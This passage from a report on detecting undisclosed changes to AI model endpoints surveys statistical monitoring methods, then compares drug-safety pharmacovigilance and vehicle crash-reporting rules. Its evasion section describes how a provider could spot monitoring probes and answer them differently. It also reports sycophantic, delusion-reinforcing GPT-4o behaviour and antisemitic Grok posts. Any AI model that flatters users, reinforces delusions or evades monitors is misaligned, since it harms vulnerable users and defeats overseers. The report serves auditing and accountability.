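The more important limitation is that Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots, which OpenAI openly offered as different versions. They showed that the two versions differed, but did not catch a fixed version changing. They also ran the same version twice, a check that later tests depend on. On the opinion survey, GPT-3.5's answers differed between repeat runs 2.8% of the time for the March version and 7% for the June version, while 27% of answers changed between March and June. The repeat runs help show how much of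 that 27% was chance.

### Snapshots that seem to have changed

There is now some evidence that a model's behaviour can change while its identifier stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` to decide how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. Facchini made 5,400 requests in September 2025 and repeated them a year later with the same prompts. The model favoured founders from elite universities both times, but the premium they received was about a fifth smaller in the second test, and the overall pattern of bias was significantly different. Three other models from the 2025 test were no longer available through the same route.

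Facchini distinguishes version drift, in which the provider changes how it serves the same model, from product drift, in which the provider puts another model behind the identifier or removes the model. The GPT-4.1 result looks like version drift, but Facchini calls this an interpretation because nothing in the data identifies the cause. The 2025 software also didn't save the model name returned with each reply, so the evidence that the same snapshot answered in both years comes from the code that requested it.

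*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports drift in a Claude 4.6 model, whose weights Anthropic promises not to update. One component of the model's yes-no bias halved while a closely related one stayed exactly the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. The paper suggests that the model's policy on when to reason before answering may have changed rather than its abilities.

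The evidence in a third case is weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) infers a silent update to `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` by comparing eight runs in May 2026 with eight in June. An effect that averaged 1.18 in May was exactly zero in every June run. The paper calls an update the only plausible explanation and reports checking the procedure and the identifier, but a fault in the researchers' software could also produce eight exact zeros.

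Studies like these date a change only to within a month or a year. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that none of the drift studies it reviews states its measurement resolution, so readers can't tell how large a change each could have missed.

### Testing whether two sets of replies match

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem. A tester sends about 25 prompts to a service, ten times each, and collects the same number of replies from a reference. The reference can be a copy of an open model on the tester's own computer, or the same service at an earlier date. Software then counts how often replies have the same character in the same position. If replies from different sources match less often than replies from the same source, the two sources are probably running different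 configurations.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints (addresses where customers send requests for a particular model) through which nine companies offered Meta's open Llama models. It flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed an optimization that alters replies. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this connection, and the code is public, so others can repeat the audit.

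### Sending one letter and reading the probabilities

Small changes to a model are hard to detect from the text of its replies. If the probability of the most likely first word falls from 61% to 55%, the reply will usually still begin with that word. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities (log probabilities) of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, and Chauvin and colleagues use these instead. Their method, log probability tracking, sends the single letter "x", requests one token and records the log probabilities. It repeats this many times and compares the results from two periods.

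The numbers vary a little even when nothing has changed, partly because other customers' requests share the server, so the method averages them. Let $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ be the average log probability of token $i$ in the first period and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ its average in the second. If $n$ different tokens appear in the two periods together, the distance between the periods is

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

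If a token wasn't likely enough to appear in one reply's list, the method assigns it the lowest value in that list.

Suppose a tester sends "x" to Harbor 3 three times on Monday and three times on Tuesday, and only two tokens ever appear.

| Request | "It" | "Hello" |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, first | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Monday, second | −0.52 | −1.18 |
| Monday, third | −0.48 | −1.22 |
| Tuesday, first | −0.60 | −1.00 |
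| Tuesday, second | −0.62 | −0.98 |
| Tuesday, third | −0.58 | −1.02 |

The averages for "It" are −0.50 and −0.60, and those for "Hello" are −1.20 and −1.00. The distance is therefore

$$S=\frac{0.10+0.20}{2}=0.15$$

To find out whether 0.15 could be chance, the method uses a permutation test. It ignores the days, shuffles the six requests into two groups of three and recalculates the distance. If the day made no difference, shuffled groups should often be as far apart as the real ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a distance at least as large as the real one:

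$$p=\frac{\text{number of shuffles with a distance of at least } S}{\text{number of shuffles}}$$

Six requests can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped reach 0.15, so the p-value is 2 in 20, or 0.10. With three requests a day, the p-value can never be lower than that, however large the change. With ten requests in each period, there are 184,756 possible splits, and the p-value can fall to about 0.00001.

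Fine-tuning and quantization usually alter weights throughout a model, so they slightly shift its reply to almost any prompt. Even the prompt "x" could therefore reveal a change meant to affect, say, medical answers. Chauvin and colleagues tested this on five small open models, making 58 altered versions of each by fine-tuning, adding noise or deleting weights. They scored each detection method by how often it ranked a changed model above an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance. The costs below are for sampling every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

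| Method | Prompts | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 1, with a one-token reply | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 100, multiple choice | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25, with 50-token replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference between the first two scores may be due to chance, but the first method costs less than a thousandth as much as the second. The first method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had more trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

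### What four months of monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt "x" to 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints and seven providers. Two of these seem to be duplicates, because a free endpoint and its paid counterpart changed together.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. A hosting company can change how it runs a model even when the weights are public. The other changes included one to xAI's Grok 4 and one to GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. None of the 19 endpoints at OpenAI itself showed a change. At the average rate for all providers, about six would have, so OpenAI's endpoints were probably steadier than most.

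OpenAI may still have made changes. Chauvin and colleagues had no list of real changes to calibrate against, so they set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. They compared each run of 24 hourly requests with the next, and counted a change only if $S$ exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. A distance of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the recorded tokens typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The 0.15 in the Harbor 3 example would not have counted, and the field study probably would not have reported many of the small changes that the method detected in the laboratory.

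The monitoring also ended in 2025. It found no change in `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` from June to December of that year, which neither supports nor contradicts the claim that OpenAI changed the model in spring 2026. Facchini's two tests were a year apart, so the change in GPT-4.1 could have come after the monitoring stopped or been too small for it to detect.

In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

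### Methods that need only text

Most services don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic's API as returning none in March 2025, so a method that relies on them couldn't have detected the serving faults in Claude that summer.

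*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that detects changes using "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a very low temperature, even a tiny change in the tokens' scores greatly changes how often each one appears. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so that each appears half the time, and an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises from 50% to 50.2%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%.

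Such prompts are fairly easy to find. B3IT sends short random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps any that get different replies. It samples these 50 times as a baseline, and later checks five of them with three requests each. An input whose top two tokens are still tied will return the same token all three times in a quarter of checks by chance, but five such inputs will all do so in only about one check in a thousand. In laboratory tests, the method scored 0.9 at a cost of about $2.20 a year.

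Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate run, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On January 29, 2026, the company had begun sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer who logged only the requested name would have recorded the wrong model from that day on.

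B3IT is hardest to use on the leading closed models. The study of 131 endpoints excluded any that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average. The method also requires setting the temperature, which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra don't allow, and seeing the first token, which some reasoning models hide.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends the same ordinary prompts to every endpoint. It makes 800 short requests, converts the replies into numerical representations of their meaning and stores the result as a fingerprint. Every few hours it takes a new fingerprint and compares it with the baseline using a permutation test. Evidence of a change accumulates over successive fingerprints, and when it passes a threshold, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

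In controlled tests, the system detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantization on the next fingerprint. A cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. In November 2025, the system monitored several companies' endpoints for Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot's own endpoint was completely stable, while almost every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm. In December, the system flagged Parasail, another host, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

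An endpoint like DeepInfra's is a problem for any method that compares a service with its own past behavior. *KBF* (2026) rejects such methods for relays, which forward requests to other companies' models, because relays change so often that testers can't collect a stable baseline.

### What an alarm leaves open

Suppose somebody had been sending "x" to Harbor 3 every hour, and the distance jumped on the afternoon before the father's conversation with Robin. The investigator could reasonably ask the AI company what it changed that afternoon, and the company could hardly deny that something had changed. But she wouldn't know which layer had changed. Parasail's replacement hardware and Together's replacement model both set off alarms, and neither alarm showed what had changed. Other tests try to identify which model is answering. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026)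 cites one that distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight questions. These tests choose from a list of known models, so they don't help when the provider has kept the model and changed something around it.

She also wouldn't know whether the change was harmful, because a different reply to "x" has no obvious connection with doses of syrup. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how GPT-5 replied to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Through the alias `gpt-5-chat-latest`, harmful behaviours such as flattery and reinforcing delusions outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one in August 2025. By early October the ratio had roughly reversed. A detector would have raised the same alarm if the behaviour had worsened instead. It could also miss a harmful change, such as a new filter that changes replies to medical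 questions but not to "x".

An alarm, or the lack of one, does not establish what a particular customer received. When Anthropic's router was sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, a tester making 24 requests a day would have had only about an 18% chance of reaching one of those servers, if each request were routed independently. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the average would move by only 16% of the difference between good and bad servers. To push $S$ above 1.0, the log probabilities on the bad servers would have to differ by more than 6 on average, an enormous change. Because the routing was sticky, the tester might also never have left the good servers. Brief faults are easy to miss too. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, which would exclude the 16-hour fault in Grok's instructions in July 2025.

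The largest gap is that nearly all these tests use APIs, while most of the people in the lawsuits over GPT-4o were using ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants paste messages into ChatGPT by hand and compared the results with those from the API endpoints that OpenAI provides for evaluating the same chat models. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and ChatGPT referred the user to outside help 40 times as often as the API did. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. A fortyfold difference is hard to dismiss, but the exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only 14 conversations and agreement between graders was moderate.

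An API test would also have missed the sycophantic GPT-4o update and Anthropic's 2026 faults, because they didn't affect the companies' APIs. If xAI's account is right, the same is true of the July fault in Grok's instructions.

### Evasion and the lack of ground truth

A provider could try to hide a change by recognizing the monitoring requests and treating them differently, or by no longer returning probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Text-only tests are easier to defeat. Cai and colleagues found that trained classifiers did no better than chance at distinguishing a quantized model from the original. Model equality testing also did no better than chance when only a fifth of the replies came from the quantized model. Hardware-generated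 proof of which model replied would be much harder to fake, but the provider has to agree to supply it.

It isn't always clear whether an obstacle to outside testing is deliberate. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when requests came through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. This makes a one-token test more expensive, but OpenAI may have had an unrelated reason for the change.

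Evasion is probably a minor problem for most incident investigations, since a company that changes its servers every week usually isn't trying to hide anything. The lack of ground truth is more serious. Only one of the 37 changes in the log probability study and the eight in the B3IT study has direct public confirmation, which comes from Together's changelog. Some of the others may be false alarms. One of the 37 probably reflects a superficial change in how the service converts tokens into text, since the tokens changed and the probabilities did not. Nobody knows how many real changes the tests missed, because the providers haven't published complete lists of changes.

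Providers could solve most of these problems by running the tests themselves, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest. Anthropic could send the prompt "x" to each group of servers separately, so that averaging wouldn't hide a fault affecting 0.8% of requests. It could also compare each alarm with its list of that day's changes.

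## How drug safety traces harm to a product and a batch

Outside tests can show that a service changed, but not that the change hurt anyone. Drug regulators start from reports of suspected reactions and trace them back to a product, and sometimes to a batch. This monitoring of medicines after they go on sale is called pharmacovigilance. It exists because clinical trials are too small and too short to reveal rare reactions, just as an AI company can't test a model on everything that millions of people will type.

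### From a suspected reaction to a recall

Suppose the father had given the right dose and the syrup itself had made his daughter ill. He, her doctor or a pharmacist could report this to the manufacturer or the national regulator. This is called spontaneous reporting, and it depends on someone suspecting the drug and taking the trouble to report it.

The *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), an international standard that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has adopted, requires a valid report to have only a suspected reaction, a suspected product, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. An age or a sex, though not a username, is enough to make a patient identifiable, because the aim is only to establish that a real person exists.

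Once a company's staff have these four facts, they have 15 calendar days to pass on an urgent case, such as a serious reaction that the drug's label doesn't mention. They should also ask the reporter for missing details and write a chronological account of what happened to the patient.

People describe the same reaction in different words, so staff translate each description into a standard term from MedDRA, a medical dictionary that regulators share. "I couldn't get her to wake up properly" might become "somnolence". The report also includes the original words, so a later reader can check the translation.

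Regulators then pool the reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to process about 6 million a year in seven databases, which it began merging into one system in 2026. Regulators often receive the same case more than once, for example from both a patient and a doctor. *Influence of differential source patterns in the detection of signals* pooled US, Japanese and World Health Organization data, and removing duplicates reduced the total from 65.6 million reports to 55.8 million.

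Software searches the pool for drugs and reactions that appear together more often than expected. Such a pair is called a signal, and it does not by itself prove that the drug caused the reaction. Assessors read the individual cases, look for other explanations and may ask the manufacturer for more data. If they conclude that the drug is probably the cause, the regulator can change the label, restrict who may take the drug, have certain batches recalled or take the drug off the market.

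### Why a brand name is not enough

Biological medicines, such as insulin, antibodies and blood products, come from living material and are much harder to reproduce exactly than most ordinary pills. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2016) warns that even a minor change in a manufacturing step can affect their safety. Manufacturers often change their processes, for instance when they switch facilities or source materials, and the product usually keeps its name. One brand name can therefore cover several slightly different medicines over time, as "GPT-4o" covered several checkpoints.

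Between 1998 and 2004, a growing number of patients in Europe developed a rare condition in which antibodies stop the body from making red blood cells. Researchers eventually linked it to a manufacturing change in Eprex, an anaemia drug already on sale. According to *Biosimilars 101*, finding the drug responsible was slow and difficult even though only three of its type were on the market.

The contamination of heparin, a blood thinner, shows how much batch numbers can help in tracing harm. From November 19, 2007, dialysis patients in several US states had allergic-type reactions within minutes of starting a session. *Acute Allergic-Type Reactions Among Patients Undergoing Hemodialysis* (2008), an early report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that most of them had received heparin made by Baxter. In early January 2008, the available reports pointed to particular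 lots, or batches. According to the FDA's *Public Health Advisory*, Baxter recalled nine lots on January 17, and the FDA began inspecting Baxter's US manufacturing the same day.

That recall was too narrow. By February 11, Baxter (2008) had received reports of similar reactions to other lots, and it widened the recall that month. In April, an international team identified the contaminant, which had arrived with heparin from factories in China. Investigators had quickly used the lot numbers to find the right manufacturer, but the fault came from further up the supply chain and affected more than those nine lots. Someone who traced the overdoses to Robin could make the same mistake by shutting down Robin but not Wren, the other chain's chatbot, which runs on the same checkpoint.

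Investigators later studied 152 of the reactions. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that every facility with a reaction had Baxter's heparin, compared with 4% of facilities without reactions. For 130 reactions, the investigators knew which lots the facility had in stock, and in 128 of these the stock included contaminated heparin. They knew which lot the patient had received in only 54 cases, of which 52 involved contaminated heparin. Even in a national investigation, they couldn't match most patients to a lot, so they relied heavily on stock records. A log of which configurations an AI company was serving on a given day could serve the same purpose when nobody knows which configuration a user reached.

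Most people who received the contaminated heparin probably noticed nothing. In *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2014) think it likely that millions of US patients were exposed, but MIT News reports that hundreds of people in the US and several other countries had allergic reactions.

### A required field that usually stays empty

A 2010 amendment to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires EU member states to take "all appropriate measures" to identify any biological medicine in a report by its name and batch number. The rule took effect in 2012.

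Vermeer, Giezen and colleagues (2019), in *Identifiability of Biologicals in Adverse Drug Reaction Reports*, checked 49,003 reports that European patients and health workers made between January 2011 and June 2016. The reports named suspected biological medicines 52,591 times. The researchers could identify the product in 96.7% of these mentions, but found a batch number for only 20.5%.

The rule seems to have made little difference. The share with a batch number was 29.3% in 2011, before the rule took effect, and 11.4% in 2012. It then rose slowly to 23.5% in the first half of 2016, still below its 2011 level.

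Immunoglobulins, which manufacturers make from donated blood plasma, raise the 20.5% average. Reports on them included a batch number 69.3% of the time, perhaps because hospitals already track blood products carefully. For the other nine classes of medicine, the share was about 10%. For follitropin alfa, a fertility drug, it was 1.8%.

Other databases have the same gap.

| Database | Period | Medicines | Share with a batch number |
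|---|---|---|---|
| US | 2004 to 2010 | Biological | 24.0% |
| US | 2004 to 2010 | Ordinary (small-molecule) | 7.4% |
| EU | 2004 to 2010 | Biological | 21.1% |
| EU | 2004 to 2010 | Ordinary (small-molecule) | 3.6% |
| EU | 2011 to mid-2016 | Biological, ten classes | 20.5% |
| Netherlands | 2009 to 2014 | Biological, made with genetic engineering | 5% |

The Dutch figure comes from *Traceability of Biologics in The Netherlands* (Klein, Scholl and colleagues, 2015), which also investigated why the batch number field stays empty. Hospital pharmacists from 34 of 93 hospitals answered its survey. None of the 34 hospitals routinely put batch numbers in its pharmacy system, its record of administered drugs or its patients' health records. All of them wrote the numbers down when preparing a drug for a patient, but only pharmacy staff could see those notes. Many pharmacists complained that the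 barcodes on packages didn't contain the batch number, so nobody could record it by scanning. Fourteen of the 34 respondents didn't know that a report should include the batch number.

Access to the batch number clearly matters, but it isn't enough. Hospital pharmacists gave the number in 36% of their reports, compared with about 2% for hospital doctors and nurses. In the US and EU data for 2004 to 2010, consumers were the group most likely to give a batch number for a biological medicine, possibly because they had the package at home.

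A version field on an AI incident form would probably do worse than the batch number field on a drug report, because a batch number is printed on the box, whereas the father never saw any identifier for Harbor 3's checkpoint. Training and reminders might help a little. The pharmacists suggested a barcode that includes the batch number, which seems more promising because nobody would have to copy the number by hand. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a "report" button that attaches the request number automatically.

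Regulators accept reports that lack a batch number; if they rejected them, they would lose most of their evidence. The number isn't among the four requirements for a valid report, and commenters on the EMA guideline pointed out that reporters may not know it. EMA asks companies to follow up when it is missing. The Czech regulator, SUKL, goes further in *Reporting ADRs related to MP of biological origin*, which requires companies to describe their attempts to get the number, even if they fail. An AI incident report could likewise describe attempts to identify the checkpoint, so that readers can tell whether the provider refused to identify it or nobody asked.

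### The reporting odds ratio

Regulators usually don't know how many people took a drug, so they can't calculate how often it causes a reaction. Instead, they often compare the share of each drug's reports that mention the reaction. The same method could be applied to AI models. If overdoses make up a larger share of the complaints about one model checkpoint than about another, that checkpoint may be more dangerous.

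Suppose people filed these reports about the two Harbor 3 checkpoints. The overdoses are the same 18 and 30 as before.

| | Overdose reports | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint | $a=18$ | $b=114$ |
| Old checkpoint | $c=30$ | $d=570$ |

Among reports on the new checkpoint, the odds that a report concerns an overdose are $a/b$. For the old one they are $c/d$. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) divides one by the other:

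$$\text{ROR}=\frac{a/b}{c/d}=\frac{ad}{bc}=\frac{18\times570}{114\times30}=3.0$$

With counts this small, chance could account for part of the difference. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\exp\left(\ln(\text{ROR})\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac1a+\frac1b+\frac1c+\frac1d}\right)$$

which here runs from 1.6 to 5.6. Because the whole interval is above 1, a regulator would treat this as a signal worth investigating. In practice, the comparison row for a drug usually contains every other drug in the database.

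The method works without exposure data because exposure cancels out. Let $N$ be the number of conversations with a checkpoint, $r$ the rate of overdoses, $s$ the rate of all other problems, and $p$ and $q$ the shares of each that people report. The expected number of overdose reports is $Nrp$, and the expected number of other reports is $Nsq$. Using 1 for the new checkpoint and 0 for the old, the ratio becomes

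$$\text{ROR}\approx\frac{N_1r_1p_1/(N_1s_1q_1)}{N_0r_0p_0/(N_0s_0q_0)}=\frac{r_1}{r_0}\times\frac{p_1}{p_0}\times\frac{s_0q_0}{s_1q_1}$$

The investigator wants to know the first factor. The others equal 1 only if people report overdoses equally often for both checkpoints and reports of other problems are equally frequent. The next table shows what happens when either condition fails or when people record the wrong version.

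| Situation | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint causes three times as many overdoses per conversation | 18 | 114 | 30 | 570 | 3.0 |
| Equal risk, but news coverage doubles the reporting of overdoses after launch | 12 | 114 | 30 | 570 | 2.0 |
| Equal risk, but the new checkpoint has half as many other problems | 6 | 57 | 30 | 570 | 2.0 |
| Three times the risk, but a scandal about rude replies triples other complaints | 18 | 342 | 30 | 570 | 1.0 |
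| Three times the risk, but half of the old checkpoint's reports name the new one | 33 | 399 | 15 | 285 | 1.6 |

Publicity can therefore create a false signal or hide a real one. In the third row, an improvement elsewhere makes the new checkpoint look dangerous. Exposure data would correct this impression by showing that both checkpoints had 5 reported overdoses per million conversations.

The mislabelling in the last row could easily happen in a staged rollout. If investigators assume that everyone who complained after the launch date had the new checkpoint, they will put many of the old checkpoint's reports in the wrong row. Leaving out reports with no version makes the estimate less precise. If only a fifth of the reports in each cell named the checkpoint, about the share of European reports with a batch number, the ratio would still be around 3, but the interval would run from about 0.8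 to 12, and investigators could not distinguish the signal from chance.

Even with perfect records, the ratio would be misleading if people used the two checkpoints differently. In the app for parents, the ratio would be 3.0 even though the two checkpoints were equally risky per dosing question, because the ratio adjusts for the total number of conversations but not for the mix of questions. EMA asks drug companies to look for data on how people actually use a medicine, and not to rely only on sales figures. An AI company with good logs has less need of the ratio, because it can count the dosing questions and calculate the rate directly.

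### Stopping a drug and starting it again

A doctor who suspects that a drug caused a reaction can stop the drug and see whether the reaction goes away, which is called dechallenge. If the doctor later restarts the drug and the reaction returns, the rechallenge is positive. Recovery alone is fairly weak evidence because many conditions clear up by themselves. A positive rechallenge is much stronger evidence because the timing would have to match by chance twice, but doctors rarely risk a deliberate rechallenge after a serious reaction.

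Rolling back an AI model is a dechallenge on a large scale. Suppose the AI company withdraws the new Harbor 3 checkpoint, and reported overdoses fall from 15 per million conversations to 5. The checkpoint may have caused the extra overdoses, or the flu season may have ended, so that fewer parents were asking about fever.

The company could rule out the flu as the cause by first rolling back a random half of its users and comparing the two halves. By the rule of thumb used for Claude's serving faults, it would need about 800,000 conversations in each half to reliably tell 15 reports per million from 5. The half still using the new checkpoint would have about 12 reported overdoses, 8 more than if the company had moved everyone back. No company should accept those extra overdoses to get better evidence, though it might run such a test for a fault that only makes replies too long.

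A rollback is also informative only if little else changes at the same time. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt a day before it began restoring the old weights, like a patient who stops taking two medicines a day apart. Switching a system off provides even less evidence about the cause. xAI stopped Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 by disabling the bot, which would have worked whatever had caused them. Memories left by a withdrawn checkpoint can also make the result harder to interpret, as can traces of a drug that remain in a patient's body.

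Assessors of drug reactions also ask whether a higher dose makes the reaction more likely. Anthropic had evidence of this kind on August 29, 2025, when more requests began going to the wrong servers and complaints jumped the same day.

### AI medical devices

AI products that diagnose patients or help treat them are often regulated as medical devices. Device makers have reporting duties like those of drug companies, and the FDA planned to bring device reports into its merged system by the end of May 2026. One search could then cover both drugs and devices, but it would find a software version only if someone had entered it.

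A case from breast screening shows why recording the AI's version isn't enough. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening system that began recommending three times as many women for further tests after a software update to the mammography equipment subtly altered the images it received. The AI model hadn't changed, so a report that recorded only its version would have shown no difference. Investigators would also have needed the version of the imaging software.

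Rotalinti and colleagues call this covariate drift, a change in the distribution of a model's inputs. It can also happen without any update, for instance when a hospital begins to serve older patients. An investigator therefore has to distinguish changes in the system from changes in its patients before comparing two versions.

Updates to the AI itself create a regulatory problem. In February 2026, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop on them as part of AI Airlock, its programme for testing how to regulate AI devices. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* presents the participants' views, which aren't official policy. Device rules largely assume fixed products, and even a limited change can require a new assessment, but AI devices may need frequent updates to stay safe and useful.

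In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer states in advance which changes it may make, within what limits and how it will test them. It can then make those changes without a full reassessment. UK law doesn't yet formally provide for these plans, though the MHRA supports them.

One of the workshop's cases was an NHS tool that uses a language model to summarize patient records. Participants noted that changing one layer of such a tool, for example its settings, can indirectly affect the others. They thought switching to another version of the underlying model was too risky for most plans, but that small, well-documented refinements to prompts could usually go ahead.

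That second judgment needs some caution, even though the participants required changes to stay within set performance limits, because a change's length is a poor guide to its risk. Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code was a small change that passed its tests, and xAI blamed only three lines for Grok's posts about Hitler.

Participants agreed strongly that small changes can add up. Suppose a manufacturer may release any update that raises the error rate by no more than 10% over the previous version. Five such updates could raise it by

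$$1.1^5-1\approx0.61$$

or 61%, although each one passed. Comparing every update with the originally approved version would catch this, but only if the manufacturer has kept that version or its test results.

The way people use a device can also change. Doctors who trust the NHS tool may check its summaries less carefully after a year, so more errors reach patients even if the software stays the same. The workshop suggested watching for signs of this, such as shorter review times. It also recommended that any safety rollback feed into the device's monitoring, which would give regulators a record of dechallenges. Returning to a process without AI could be difficult, however, because hospitals may have reorganized their staff and work around the tool.

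### Carrying the system over to AI

Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) propose adapting pharmacovigilance methods to monitor AI systems in healthcare and beyond. Several parts of the drug safety system would transfer fairly easily. AI incident reports could have a low minimum standard, with follow-up for missing details and a shared vocabulary for harms. Drug regulators' categories for misuse and off-label use would also help, since people may ask a pharmacy's chatbot for advice it was never meant to give.

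EMA's approach to manufacturing changes may be the most useful one for AI companies to copy. After a significant change to a biological medicine, the manufacturer should watch for problems with the new batches in particular, for a period agreed with the regulator. An AI company could do the same after each new checkpoint by comparing harms under the new and old checkpoints for a few weeks.

But AI companies change their products much faster. The first heparin recall came 59 days after the first reactions. In the spring of 2026, Claude Code went through at least five configurations in 47 days. The faulty instructions in Grok lasted 16 hours, so a report that met a 15-day deadline could arrive long after they were gone, when it would help to trace the harm but not to stop it.

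Frequent changes also divide the reports into smaller groups. If the 18 overdoses had been spread over six configurations, no single configuration would have stood out. Investigators could still group configurations that share a component, such as a checkpoint or a system prompt, but only if the record listed the components separately. Heparin investigators could group lots by supplier in the same way.

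A chatbot's behaviour also depends on what the user writes. Patients react differently to the same drug, but a vial's contents don't depend on who receives it. A checkpoint might answer dosing questions correctly in English but incorrectly in Polish, or fail only after a long conversation. Companies may have the exact text a user sent, which gives them an advantage over doctors, who often have to rely on a patient's memory of what they took and when.

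A software fault can reach every user at once. In the heparin outbreak, investigators could compare hospitals that used Baxter's product with hospitals that didn't. If an AI company moves all its users to a new checkpoint overnight, investigators can only compare the results with an earlier period, when the news, the season and users' questions may have been different. A staged rollout creates something like separate batches, provided the company records which users received which checkpoint.

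A company can withdraw a model checkpoint in minutes, while a hospital has to find every recalled vial on its shelves. But recalled vials of heparin let chemists identify the contaminant months after the first recall. Investigators can examine a withdrawn checkpoint only if the company has kept a copy.

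## What mandatory incident reports ask about versions

Laws in the United States and the European Union require some companies to tell a regulator about certain serious harms involving their AI systems. These laws could also require companies to name the exact version involved, but some of the reporting forms have no version field. Others have several, though even the longest form leaves out most of a chatbot's configuration.

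### Crashes of automated cars

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected crash reports from the makers and operators of automated cars since 2021. Its current rules, in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), cover self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person watches the road, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The deadline is five days if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. Less serious crashes of self-driving cars go into monthly reports. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation.

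The form had one version field at first. In 2023 NHTSA added two more, so that companies reported the system, hardware and software versions separately. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the published data, defines each as the version number in use at the time of the incident. Each field also had a box for "unknown" and another for claiming that the answer was confidential. If a carmaker had fitted new cameras to half its cars and new software to all of them, NHTSA could have used the separate fields to compare the old and new cameras.

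An amendment that took effect in June 2025 seems to have undone this. The current order mentions only one version field, "automation feature version", and describes the answer as a name, "such as a trade name or other designator". Under a literal reading, "Full Self-Driving" might be enough. Companies must update a report on a serious crash when they learn something materially new about any of nine items, including the damage and the narrative. The version isn't one of them, so it's unclear whether a company that first answered "unknown" would have to fill it in later.

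Most of the other changes reduced paperwork. NHTSA stopped requiring updates that contained nothing new, stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, and added a damage threshold for reporting minor crashes of self-driving cars.

NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to withhold three fields: the version, the narrative, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, if the company files the request properly, the agency keeps this information confidential until its chief counsel rules on the request.

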